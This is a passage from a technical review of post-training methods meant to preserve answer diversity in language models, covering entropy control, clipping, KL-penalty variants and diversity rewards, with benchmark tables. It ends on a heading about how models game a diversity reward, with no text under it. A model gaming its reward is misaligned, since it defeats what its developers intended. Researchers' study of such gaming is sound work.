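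[log Z(x) + (1/L) · log π(y | x) − b · r̂ − (1/L) · log π_ref(y | x)]²

where L is the answer's length in tokens, r̂ is its reward after GRPO's group normalisation and b is 15. A small extra network learns Z(x). Dividing by L prevents long answers from producing unstable updates. A further weight corrects for samples from a slightly older version of the model, and without it average accuracy fell from 35.6% to 26.7%.

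Without the division by L, the loss is zero when π is proportional to π_ref · exp(15 r̂), which is the optimum for maximising reward with a KL penalty of weight 1/15. Zhu and colleagues prove that trajectory balance has the same expected gradient as minimising the reverse KL divergence from the target, which is equivalent to maximising reward with that penalty. FlowRL is therefore closer to ordinary reinforcement learning than its contrast between matching a distribution and maximising reward suggests. With right-or-wrong rewards, its target keeps the reference model's proportions among correct answers.

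Qwen2.5-32B's average accuracy across six mathematics benchmarks was 48.4% with FlowRL, 43.3% with PPO and 38.3% with GRPO. The 7-billion-parameter version averaged 35.6% with FlowRL and 32.5% with GRPO. On the AMC 2023 competition, however, FlowRL scored below GRPO at both sizes, by ten points for the smaller model.

The evidence on diversity is weaker. GPT-4o-mini rated FlowRL's solutions to competition problems nearly twice as diverse as those of PPO, the most diverse baseline, but its ratings included wrong answers. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, going from one attempt to 16 added 19 points for FlowRL and 20 for GRPO, so repeated sampling helped FlowRL no more than GRPO. In the tests by Sinha and colleagues, FlowRL settled on a single region of the two-dimensional grid and recovered fewer valid hypotheses than GRPO on two of the three HypoSpace tasks.

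*LAD* (2026) also fits a distribution based on advantages, but it needs no extra network and takes about as much compute to train as GRPO. According to Lochab and colleagues, its target preserves the previous model's proportions among correct answers, so, like FlowRL, it would retain an existing imbalance.

### Outcomes and mediocre answers

IPS-GRPO works only if a program can sort answers into meaningful outcomes. If every essay in a group counts as a separate outcome, all have the same frequency and the scaling has no effect. Grouping mathematics solutions by their final answer is too coarse, because every correct solution falls into one outcome. The method needs a rule of intermediate detail, such as one that groups solutions by strategy, and an error in that rule would change the rewards directly. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that IPS-GRPO also does not carry over to PPO with a learned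 estimate of the average reward.

Reward-proportional sampling suits a checker that gives 1 or 0, because all correct answers are equally likely and wrong ones are never sampled. It works less well with graded rewards. Suppose one excellent answer has a reward of 1 and 100 mediocre ones have 0.1 each. The mediocre answers have a combined reward of 10, so the model gives the excellent one only about 9% of the time. Scores from a reward model can also be negative, so a developer must convert them into positive numbers before sampling in proportion to them.

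Sharpening the rewards reduces the share of mediocre answers. If the model samples in proportion to the cube of the reward, the excellent answer's share rises from 9% to 91%. But sharpening also reduces the share of answers that are almost as good. A second answer with a reward of 0.9 would be 0.73 times as likely as the best one under the cube, and 0.22 times as likely if the model sampled in proportion to exp(15r), where r is the reward.

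## Entropy terms, clipping limits and other penalties

Many developers work with token probabilities to avoid having to group answers by outcome. Some limit the updates that make those probabilities more uneven, some add a bonus for keeping them even, and others change the penalty for diverging from the reference model. None of these methods measures whether two answers differ in meaning.

### Why entropy falls

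Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and coding problems, without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. They tracked the average entropy of the next token. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. In every run, accuracy R and entropy H stayed close to a simple curve:

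R = −a · exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. For example, if a is 0.2 and b is 0.7, accuracy rises from 16% at an entropy of 1 to 37% at 0.5 and a maximum of 50% at zero. Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models and predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with an average error of about one percentage point. Three reinforcement learning algorithms gave the same curve.

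The curve from Cui and colleagues shows that reward rises as entropy falls. They conclude that the model gains reward by using up entropy and stops improving when none is left, but removing wrong answers would also raise reward and lower entropy. The earlier example had two right answers, at 9% and 1%, and 90 wrong ones at 1% each, for an entropy of 4.41. If training removed every wrong answer and kept the nine-to-one ratio between the right ones, the entropy would fall to 0.33 with no loss of variety among correct answers. Cui and colleagues also caution that the relation may not be universal, since other groups saw different patterns with other models and with training data from outside the model.

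Their explanation of the fall itself is on firmer ground. For a small update to a table of softmax probabilities, they show that

change in H ≈ −η · Cov(log π(y), π(y) · A(y))

where η is the step size, A is the advantage, and the covariance is over the model's own answers. Entropy falls when probable answers also tend to have high advantages. Suppose there is one right answer and one wrong one. If the right answer has a probability of 80%, entropy falls at a rate of 0.07 per unit of step size. If it has a probability of 20%, entropy rises at the same rate, because the update moves the model towards an even split. The factor π(y) is the source of the feedback loop that favours common answers.

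In a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B, the measured covariance closely followed the fall in entropy. The covariance stayed positive throughout and was highest on easy problems, where the model's most probable answers were usually right.

### How clipping holds back rare tokens

Clipping in PPO and GRPO usually starts when a token's probability reaches 1.2 times its old value. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, points out that this restricts rare tokens much more than common ones. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. For a token at 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, above any possible probability, so it can rise freely to 0.999, reducing the combined probability of all its alternatives from 0.1 to 0.001. In DAPO's training runs, the tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2.

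DAPO raises the upper limit to 1.28, a change called Clip-Higher. The rare token can now rise from 1% to 1.28% in one round. If it reached its limit in every round of sampling, it would go from 1% to 50% in 16 rounds, compared with 22 under the usual limit. The higher limit can help only if the rare token appears in the samples.

The recipe leaves the lower limit at 0.8. That limit applies to tokens with negative advantages, and loosening it would let training push their probabilities towards zero. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) supports treating the limits separately. Disabling them one at a time showed that the upper limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it.

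In DAPO's tests on Qwen2.5-32B, Clip-Higher raised entropy but added only two of the 20 points the full recipe gained on the AIME 2024 competition, where the score rose from 30% to 50%. Dropping prompts whose answers were all right or all wrong added eight points.

### Holding back a few influential tokens

Cui and colleagues apply their covariance result more directly. They give each token in a batch a score:

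cᵢ = (log πᵢ − mean log π) · (Aᵢ − mean A)

In the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the average token score was 0.003, but the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65. Clip-Cov randomly picks about one in 5,000 of the batch's tokens, all with scores between 1 and 5, and leaves them out of the update. KL-Cov takes the tokens with the highest scores and penalises any change in their probabilities since the model wrote the answers.

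Cui and colleagues attribute the collapse mainly to probable tokens with high advantages, but such tokens are unlikely to get the highest scores. A log-probability can't exceed zero, so if the average is −0.5, the first factor is at most 0.5. In a group of eight answers, no advantage can exceed about 2.6, so a probable token in a right answer scores below 1.4. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, a token in it with a probability of 0.2% scores 5.7. Under these assumptions, both methods mostly stop training from making rare tokens in wrong answers even rarer. This could preserve useful variety, since a wrong answer may contain good steps.

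The table shows accuracy in per cent after training on mathematics problems.

| Training | 7B model, seven benchmarks | 32B model, seven benchmarks | 32B model, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 | 21.8 |
| Clip-Higher | 38.8 | 47.2 | 35.6 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 | 32.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 | 36.8 |

When GRPO's entropy had levelled off, KL-Cov's was more than ten times as high. However, Cui and colleagues saw no relationship between the entropy level they maintained and the model's accuracy. Their scores measure success on single attempts, so they don't show whether the models kept more strategies.

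The later paper *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several methods at two model sizes and found no stable ranking. Clip-Cov had the best average accuracy for the 3-billion-parameter model and KL-Cov for the 7-billion-parameter one. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, DAPO gave the larger model its best accuracy with one attempt (77.2%), but KL-Cov did better with 64 attempts (94.0% against 92.6%). A model trained with GTPO, another variant of GRPO, lost nearly all its entropy early in training and still reached 71.0% with one attempt.

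The larger model's Clip-Cov run failed late in training, so a long run without trouble at one scale doesn't guarantee the same at another. Between steps 3,600 and 4,000, its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2% as its answers reached the length limit without giving a result in the required format. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical problems in post-training, reports a better result from training an agent. Clip-Cov kept entropy falling slowly, from about 0.73 to 0.64, after the developers' earlier attempts to control it had failed.

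### Entropy bonuses and floors

A more traditional approach in reinforcement learning is to add the average entropy of the next token, multiplied by a coefficient, to the objective. The coefficient is hard to choose. In Cui and colleagues' tests, 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, while 0.01 made entropy explode. Setting it to 0.005 kept entropy stable but did not improve accuracy over the other runs. A KL penalty towards the reference model also stabilised entropy, but it lowered accuracy.

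Other groups also had trouble with entropy bonuses. In *DyJR* (2026), GRPO scored 29.8 without an entropy bonus and 29.7 with one, while a method that replayed recent successful answers scored 34.1. *DyJR* tested only one setup for the bonus. In small pilot runs for *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), pass@32 on hard olympiad problems peaked at 28.0% after five steps with an entropy bonus, then fell. With a novelty bonus, it reached the same peak and remained stable through step 20.

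An entropy floor replaces the fixed coefficient with one that rises when entropy drops below a chosen threshold and falls when entropy recovers. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested thresholds of 0.2, taken from earlier work, and 0.3657, the model's entropy before training. A floor avoids guessing a coefficient but still requires choosing a threshold. The starting entropy is a questionable target because it includes the model's uncertainty about steps it later learns to get right.

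*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) changes the advantage instead. It gives a little extra credit, up to a cap, to tokens chosen where the model was uncertain. Training treats that credit as a fixed number, so the update reinforces decisions made under uncertainty without directly pushing the model to become more uncertain.

### Splitting the KL penalty

An entropy bonus is already part of the KL penalty used in RLHF and DPO. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, write the penalty as two terms:

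β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = −β · H(π) + β · H(π, π_ref)

H(π) is the entropy of the model's answers. H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy, −Σ π(y) log π_ref(y), which is high when the model writes text that is unlikely under the reference model. Subtracting the penalty thus rewards variety and discourages departures from the reference, with the same weight β on both. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the entropy its own weight α and maximises

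E[r(y)] + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref)

The optimum is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) · exp(r(y)/α)

Raising α with β fixed weakens the influence of both the reward and the reference model, so the distribution becomes more even. Raising β with α fixed strengthens the reference model's influence without changing the effect of differences in reward. Setting α equal to β gives ordinary RLHF.

In the earlier example, the reference model gives answer A 90% of the time and B 10%, but 60% of raters prefer B.

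| α | β | Share of A at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 14% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 28% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 45% |
| 1 | 1 | 86% |
| 1 | 0 | 40% |

Only the last row matches the raters exactly, but separate weights of 1 and 0.1 come much closer than the ordinary penalty does at either setting.

The same change works in DPO, where the loss for each pair becomes

−log σ( α log [π(y_w | x) / π(y_l | x)] − β log [π_ref(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

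At the optimum, α/β acts as a temperature applied to whole answers, which keeps them in the same order of likelihood. Ordinary temperature scaling can change which complete answers are most likely, because it adjusts each token's probability independently of what can follow it.

Weakening the reference model's influence can also make bad texts more likely. If two texts have equal rewards but one is a million times less likely than the other under the reference model, it becomes only four times less likely at the optimum with α = 1 and β = 0.1. There are far more bad texts than good ones, so even a good reward model may not score the bad ones low enough to keep the trained model from producing them. Removing the reference term altogether led to meaningless strings in the first version of Xiao and colleagues' remedy for preference collapse.

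Slocum and colleagues tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on chat preferences with β = 0.1 and α/β between 1 and 11, then sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. They paired three measures of diversity with three of quality. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than DPO with ordinary temperature scaling on all nine pairs, and on six it beat every sampling method they tried, including ones that discard unlikely tokens. Raising α still lowered quality, but it did not turn the answers mostly into nonsense the way high token temperatures did.

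They also trained a Mistral base model that had been through SFT and tested it on mathematics. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems. The hard set consisted of school problems that had taken another model more than 64 attempts. With 128 attempts at these, Soft Preference Learning solved 10% more than DPO and 4% more than DPO with a higher temperature. It needed 84 attempts to match DPO's result with 128. These gains suggest that the added variety includes some useful solutions, but only for users who can make many attempts and check the answers.

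### Penalties based on other divergences

Developers can also replace the KL penalty with a different measure of distance. An f-divergence has the form

D_f(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π_ref(y) · f(π(y) / π_ref(y))

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(u) = u log u gives the reverse KL divergence, and f(u) = −log u gives the forward one. In 2023, Wang, Jiang and colleagues used this family to generalise DPO in a method called f-DPO. At the optimum, an answer's reward equals β · f′(π/π_ref) plus a constant. The constant cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two answers, just as it does in DPO, so each choice of f gives a loss that can learn directly from preference pairs. With the forward divergence, β · log(π/π_ref) becomes −β · π_ref/π, which falls steeply as an answer that the reference model gives becomes rare. When Slocum and colleagues tried f-DPO with a range of divergences,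 going beyond the forward KL end of the range produced incoherent text.

*The Choice of Divergence* applies the idea to RLVR, but most of its method concerns which problems the penalty applies to:

1. Before training, the starting model answers each problem eight times.
2. Problems it solves at least six or seven times, depending on the model, go into a rehearsal set. The rest go into an exploration set.
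3. For each rehearsal problem, the model writes another answer, and the problem stays in the set only if that answer is correct.
4. On exploration problems, training uses the ordinary clipped update with no divergence penalty.
5. On rehearsal problems, it uses only the divergence from the starting model, computed from stored answers.

The DPH-F version uses the forward KL divergence. Because the stored answers and their original probabilities are fixed, minimising this divergence amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers. DPH-JS uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is symmetric. Neither version requires running the reference model during training.

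The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to write database queries for the Bird benchmark and also tested it on Spider, which uses different databases. The table gives pass@16 and the accuracy of a single attempt in which the model picks its most probable token at every step. "Reverse KL" is the usual penalty.

| Model | Bird, one attempt | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, one attempt | Spider, pass@16 |
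|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 |
| DAPO | 60.0 | 69.0 | 71.1 | 76.7 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 |
| DPH-F | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 |
| DPH-JS | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 |

DPH-F and DPH-JS did better than GRPO and DAPO on every measure, but at 16 attempts both still scored below the starting model. DPH-F was no better than the reverse penalty at 16 attempts on Bird, but it did better on Spider, which suggests that rehearsal mainly keeps the model from forgetting what it could already do on other databases. The rehearsal set contains problems the starting model usually solves, so it does little to directly protect rare strategies that solve hard problems.

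Using every problem for both exploration and rehearsal raised Bird pass@16 to 76.6%, slightly above the starting model, but accuracy with one attempt fell to 57.4%, below GRPO. In mathematics, DPH-F improved on the starting model for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not for Llama. Across seven benchmarks scored with 8 to 64 attempts, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 65.4% before training, 67.7% after GRPO and 70.4% after DPH-F. For Llama the figures were 55.1%, 51.8% and 54.4%, so DPH-F recovered most of what GRPO lost.

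These experiments change the divergence, the problems it applies to and the source of the answers at once. They support rehearsal more clearly than the forward direction, which doesn't guarantee coverage even at the optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a better theoretical reason for using the forward direction. Suppose the target is the starting model's distribution with all wrong answers removed. The reverse divergence from that target is infinite if the model can give any wrong answer, while the forward divergence is finite as long as the model can produce every correct one. A developer can therefore train towards this target directly with the forward divergence but not with the reverse. Moussa and colleagues later included DPH-F in a comparison of methods that replay stored answers.

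#### The penalty in the code

Training code can't sum over all possible answers, so it estimates the KL divergence from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that an estimate can be correct on average and still produce the wrong update. The simplest estimate is log(π/π_ref) for the sampled tokens. It gives the intended gradient when it is included in the reward, but when it is added directly to the loss, its gradient averages zero, so it adds noise without holding the model near the reference.

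GRPO adds a different estimate to the loss, ρ − 1 − log ρ for each token, where ρ = π_ref/π. Its average gradient equals that of −ρ · log π with ρ held fixed. Weighting the model's own samples by ρ is equivalent to sampling the next token from the reference model, so this is the gradient of a forward divergence at each token, although the preceding text still comes from the model being trained. That would explain the accidental forward penalty that GX-Chen and colleagues mention.

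In Shah and colleagues' experiments on two models, adding the simple estimate to the reward gave higher accuracy than the settings with biased gradients, both on mathematics and on science questions outside the training data. Adding the simple estimate to the loss sometimes made training unstable, and adding GRPO's estimate to the reward caused training to collapse.

### Does token entropy measure useful variety?

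Token entropy can rise through changes in wording alone. This objection, raised earlier against measuring token entropy, is also the main objection to controlling it. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) extends the objection to the entropy of whole answers. A model can raise that entropy most easily by making more varied mistakes, because wrong answers vastly outnumber right ones.

Average token entropy can barely change when a model loses an entire solution strategy. The entropy of a whole answer is the expected sum of the entropies at each token. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens and chooses evenly between two synonyms at 200 of them. Those choices contribute 200 × log 2, or about 139 nats, while an even choice between two solution strategies at the start contributes only 0.69. If training eliminated one of the strategies, average token entropy would fall by about 0.0007, which is too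 small to notice on a chart where values are usually between 0.2 and 0.7. An entropy bonus would likewise reward preserving the synonyms far more than preserving the strategy.

In real training runs, entropy can also fall where it matters little. In *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025), it fell most in tokens unrelated to the task, while tokens important to the reasoning became more frequent. Conversely, the Olmo 3 models' answers narrowed in meaning while their wording stayed as varied as before or became more varied.

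Some token entropy plausibly reflects real choices about how to solve a problem. *Reasoning with Exploration* found higher entropy at words that connect steps of an argument, such as "because" and "however", and where models checked or corrected their own work. Rare solutions also coincided with higher entropy. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* reports a correlation between entropy and pass@32 and interprets this as a sign of genuine exploration. However, these results don't show that raising average entropy will preserve those choices, and pass@32 can rise without any new strategy.

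Measuring the entropy of final answers avoids counting synonyms as diversity, but a drop in this entropy doesn't by itself show whether the model has improved. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) grouped 256 responses per question by their final answer and found that entropy fell after RLVR at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, this may only reflect fewer mistakes, but on questions the base model almost never solved, it often meant that the trained model had concentrated its responses on a wrong answer, which makes an occasional success less likely.

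Whether an entropy bonus helps also depends on the task. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* found that a bonus improved results on Countdown, a number puzzle, but gave worse results than ordinary GRPO on MATH500. On other datasets, the bonus worked better when problems had many correct solutions, and an entropy penalty worked better when they had few.

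## Rewarding answers for differing from one another

A developer who wants answers that differ in meaning can compare whole answers and reward the differences directly. Most methods of this kind add a second score to an ordinary reinforcement learning loop:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, often four to eight.
2. A reward model or a checker scores each answer for quality.
3. Another measure scores how much each answer differs from the rest of the group.
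4. A formula combines the two scores into one reward.
5. The update makes answers with above-average rewards more likely.

An answer's difference score depends on what else the model writes. If one joke starts to dominate the samples, its score falls, which works against the feedback loop that favours common answers.

### Adding and multiplying the scores

Suppose a group contains a good answer that nearly duplicates others, a good novel answer and a bad novel answer. The last three columns show each answer's advantage, which is its combined reward minus the average for the three answers.

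| Answer | Quality | Difference | Sum | Sum with triple weight on difference | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good duplicate | 1 | 0.2 | −0.23 | −1.3 | −0.23 |
| Good and novel | 1 | 1 | +0.57 | +1.1 | +0.57 |
| Bad and novel | 0.1 | 1 | −0.33 | +0.2 | −0.33 |

In this example, adding the scores with equal weights gives the same advantages as multiplying them. If difference gets triple weight, adding reinforces the bad novel answer and makes the good duplicate less likely. Multiplying doesn't depend on finding the right weight, because tripling the difference scores triples every product and leaves their order unchanged.

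Multiplication has its own problems. The good duplicate's product is only 0.2, so a unique answer with a quality of 0.3 would beat it. The rule also fails if quality scores can be negative, because it would then favour bad answers that repeat one another. An answer with a quality of −2 scores −2 if it is unique but −0.4 if its difference score is 0.2.

### Grouping answers by meaning

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called DARLING, which multiplies each answer's quality score by its difference score. A classifier trained on human judgements of whether two answers mean the same thing sorts the answers to a prompt into clusters. An answer's difference score is the share of the other answers that fall outside its cluster. In the paper's example of four jokes about programming, two play on the double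 meaning of "bug", and each scores 2/3. The other two differ from them and from each other, so each scores 1.

Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 chat prompts, with eight answers to each. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model. The win rates are based on judgments by other language models, and the last column counts answers with different meanings on NoveltyBench, a set of open-ended prompts.

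| Training | Win rate, AlpacaEval | Win rate, creative writing | Different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 7.1% | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 54.4% | 4.34 |
| GRPO with a penalty for likely answers | 45.6% | 59.5% | 3.53 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 68.8% | 5.49 |

The 70-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. GRPO lowered its count of different answers from 2.95 to 2.31, while DARLING raised it to 4.26 and had a higher win rate than GRPO.

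Li and colleagues conclude that rewarding diversity also improves quality, because the model explores more during training. However, some of the improvement in the table comes from DARLING also dropping GRPO's division by the standard deviation. That division magnifies tiny and possibly meaningless differences when a reward model scores all the answers about the same. Dropping it from plain GRPO raised the AlpacaEval win rate to 52.6% and the creative writing win rate to 68.1%. The diversity reward therefore accounts for 2.6 points of DARLING's 6.4-point lead over GRPO on AlpacaEval and less than one point of its 7.7-point lead on creative writing.

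The added variety comes from the diversity reward, since plain GRPO without the division still gave only 2.28 different answers. But NoveltyBench's and DARLING's classifiers were trained on the same human judgements, so DARLING may score higher than it would with an independent classifier.

The mathematics results are better evidence that diversity can improve quality, because the division made no difference there. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models with 4 and 14 billion parameters, using a new classifier based on a language model's judgements of whether two solutions were equivalent. On four sets of competition problems, the smaller model's average pass@1 was 23.4% with GRPO and 26.9% with DARLING, while its average pass@128 was 53.4% with GRPO and 61.0% with DARLING. For the larger model, DARLING led by 1.9 percentage points on pass@1 and 10.2 on pass@128.

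When answers are scored only as right or wrong, DARLING gives a wrong answer no reward, however unusual it is. If every answer in a group is correct, GRPO gets no learning signal from the group, but DARLING still can if some approaches are rarer than others.

When Li and colleagues put both scores on the same scale before combining them, adding them worked nearly as well as multiplying them. The 8-billion-parameter model had an AlpacaEval win rate of 53.2% and gave 5.23 different answers.

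### Measuring the volume of a group

Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, score the group as a whole, in a method called DQO. A matrix L holds the similarity between the embeddings of every pair of answers, with each embedding scaled to length 1. The group's diversity is the determinant of L. For two answers with similarity s, this is

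det L = 1 − s²

For two answers, a similarity of 0.9 gives a determinant of 0.19, and a similarity of 0.2 gives 0.96. The determinant is the squared volume of the shape that the answers' vectors span, so nearly parallel vectors give a small volume. If two answers are identical, the volume for the whole group is zero, however different the remaining answers are. The average distance between answers, by contrast, can still be high when the answers form just two distant clusters.

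Chen and colleagues asked each trained model 100 times to recommend a city. With GRPO, 97 of the answers were Tokyo and three were New York. With average distance as the diversity reward, New Orleans and Asheville made up 85 of the answers. With the determinant, the answers included 11 cities, led by Budapest with 45. The effective number of cities was 1.1 for GRPO, 3.0 for average distance and 4.6 for the determinant, so the determinant's answers were still spread very unevenly across the 11 cities.

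The full objective adds α · log det L to the answers' total reward and subtracts the usual KL penalty. Adding a logarithm has much the same effect as multiplying, because the optimum depends on the exponential of the objective. When α equals β, a group's probability at the optimum is proportional to its determinant.

A repeated answer makes the determinant zero and its logarithm minus infinity, which would swamp every other part of the reward. Chen and colleagues therefore use det(L + I), where I is the identity matrix. Each answer's diversity credit is its own contribution to the group:

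log [det(L + I) / det(L₋ᵢ + I)]

where L₋ᵢ leaves out answer i. The change makes training stable but weakens the pressure against duplicates. For two answers, det(L + I) is 4 − s², so similarities of 0.9 and 0.2 now give 3.19 and 3.96. The gap between their logarithms shrinks from 1.62 to 0.22. When the researchers reduced the weight on I to 0.1, answers to general instructions became much more varied, but their average reward fell from 6.56 to 3.44.

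The main experiments used small models: Llama 3.2 1B for instructions, summaries and stories, and Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B for school arithmetic. People compared sets of answers to 18 prompts and rated DQO's as more diverse than the baseline's on 17 and equally diverse on the other. On arithmetic, pass@10 was 87.9% with GRPO and 91.2% with DQO, while pass@1 stayed about the same. An entropy term gave a slightly higher pass@10 of 92.6%, but it lowered the reward on instructions, while DQO raised it. Increasing DQO's α from 1 to 5 raised its arithmetic pass@10 to 93.3%.

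### Diversity credit above a quality threshold

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) presents a method called MoDA, which adds the two scores but gives no diversity credit to poor answers. Before training, the starting model writes five answers to each prompt, and a reward model scores them. Their scores set a threshold for that prompt:

τ = lowest score + a · (highest score − mean score)

During training, an answer's reward is

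quality + 100 · gate · d + penalties

The gate is 1 if the answer reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. The difference score d is half the embedding distance between the answer and the most similar other answer in the group. Two identical answers therefore both score zero, even if the rest of the group is varied. The penalties apply to excessive length, the wrong language and formatting errors.

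In the example with three answers, a gate that excludes the bad one would give it no credit for diversity, however heavily diversity is weighted. The threshold can be lenient, though. If the five starting answers score 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 and a is 0.5, the threshold is 3.5, and four of the five exceed it. Above the threshold, difference counts for much more than quality, because the quality term has an upper limit and the difference score has a weight of 100.

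MoDA also conditions the model on a mode. It samples six answers, each with a different instruction, from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6". All six roles use the same model weights, unlike methods that train separate models to differ from one another. Users can run all six roles to get several options, or leave the role out to get one answer.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and two other models of similar size on 8,000 general prompts and 2,000 open-ended ones. The table shows Qwen3-8B's results when it answered without reasoning first. The diversity scores come from open-ended prompts that were not in the training data, and accuracy is the average over seven standard tests.

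| Training | Embedding distance | Vendi Score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 1.83 | 62.9% |
| DARLING, same prompts | 0.20 | 2.33 | 57.9% |
| DivPO | 0.27 | 2.86 | 66.2% |
| MoDA | 0.48 | 4.40 | 73.2% |

When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the MoDA model gave 40 different shades, compared with 18 for the starting model.

About 84% of the increase in accuracy came from two tests, TruthfulQA and HellaSwag. Before MoDA training, the model scored only 22% and 48% on these tests without reasoning, but 65% and 71% when it could reason first. MoDA may therefore mainly have improved how the model answers such questions without reasoning.

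The diversity results were also uneven. On a task that asked for ideas for future scientific papers, MoDA's answers were less varied than DivPO's. When Qwen3-8B reasoned before answering, MoDA tripled the embedding distance between its answers on NoveltyBench, but the quality score fell from 4.90 to 3.39.

Another experiment separated the parts of the method. Its models were trained less than the one above, which probably explains why the gated version's embedding distance is lower here.

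| Reward | Embedding distance | Accuracy without roles | Accuracy with roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 0.13 | 63.2% | 61.8% |
| Sum, weight 1 on difference | 0.20 | 67.4% | 68.0% |
| Sum, weight 10 on difference | 0.98 | 64.5% | 5.7% |
| Difference only | 0.99 | 61.1% | 10.7% |
| MoDA with one role | 0.24 | 69.0% | 69.9% |
| MoDA with six roles | 0.26 | 73.2% | 71.6% |

In the rows for the sum, the results depend heavily on the weight. At a weight of 10, the answers were almost unrelated to one another and nearly always wrong. With the gate, even a weight of 100 did not cause this problem. The numbered roles seem to matter less for variety, since training with a single role produced nearly the same embedding distance as training with six.

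### Bonuses for rarely seen final answers

The difference score in these methods compares an answer only with others in its group. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) also record every final answer the model gives to each problem during training. This is practical in mathematics because a problem yields fewer than 50 distinct final answers on average, even in a large sample from the base model.

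Song and colleagues wanted to fix a loss of diversity that appears during training itself. They compared a reinforcement learning run with drawing the same number of samples from the base model. The run solved problems faster at first but eventually solved fewer of them. It also produced fewer distinct answers to the problems it had not yet solved, even though GRPO gets no reward signal from a group of answers that are all wrong. Narrowing on solved problems had apparently spread to unsolved ones, which is plausible because the model uses the same weights for both.

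Their bonus for an answer that the model has given N times is

b = min(1, √(1/N))

The bonus for an answer starts at 1 and falls to 0.5 after the answer has appeared four times and 0.1 after 100. It helped the models solve more training problems but did not consistently improve test results. Song and colleagues suspect that it wastes effort on wrong answers. One check is enough to reject a wrong answer, but the bonus keeps rewarding it, though by less each time.

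One improved version subtracts a constant. With a constant of 0.5, an answer gets a positive signal until its fourth appearance and a negative one after that. When every answer in a group is correct, the method switches off the bonus to avoid penalising the correct answer for being common. The update also applies only to the reasoning tokens before the final answer. Otherwise the model could earn the bonus by attaching an unusual number to the same reasoning.

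Another version penalises answers that repeat within the current group and needs no record of earlier ones. According to Song and colleagues, the historical bonus helps training find solutions but doesn't guarantee that the finished model gives varied answers, while the group penalty targets that variety directly.

They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems, with three runs of each method. Both the constant-baseline version and the group penalty beat GRPO at every number of attempts from 1 to 32, except for Qwen's pass@1 early in training with the historical bonus. These gains show that the models solved more problems, but not that they found more ways to solve each one, because all correct solutions to a problem share a final answer.

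### Scoring a whole set

In *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025) give one score to a set of attempts and use it to update all of them:

score = (average reward of the set) × (diversity of the set)

Both factors lie between 0 and 1. A set with three successes by different routes and a failed attempt at a fourth scores 0.75 if its diversity is 1. A set of four successes by the same route might have a diversity of 0.25 and score 0.25, while a set of four different failures scores zero. The update then reinforces every attempt in the first set, including the failure.

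DARLING and MoDA are designed to avoid rewarding failures. Hamid and colleagues deliberately reward some failures, because an unusual attempt that fails now may lead to a strategy that works later. This makes the reward signal less precise, since a useless attempt also gets credit for being in a good set. Letting each attempt belong to several sets reduces this problem. In the experiments, the model made eight attempts from a given point, and the algorithm drew several sets of four from them.

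The method adapts PPO and restarts the task from intermediate points, so it can encourage variety at later decisions as well as the first. This version works only where a program can reset the task. In two grid worlds, BabyAI and Minigrid, and on the Algorithmic Creativity benchmark, the trained models had higher success rates and covered more tasks when given several attempts. These results are weak evidence about open-ended writing, because routes through a grid are much easier to compare than essays.

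### How models game a diversity reward

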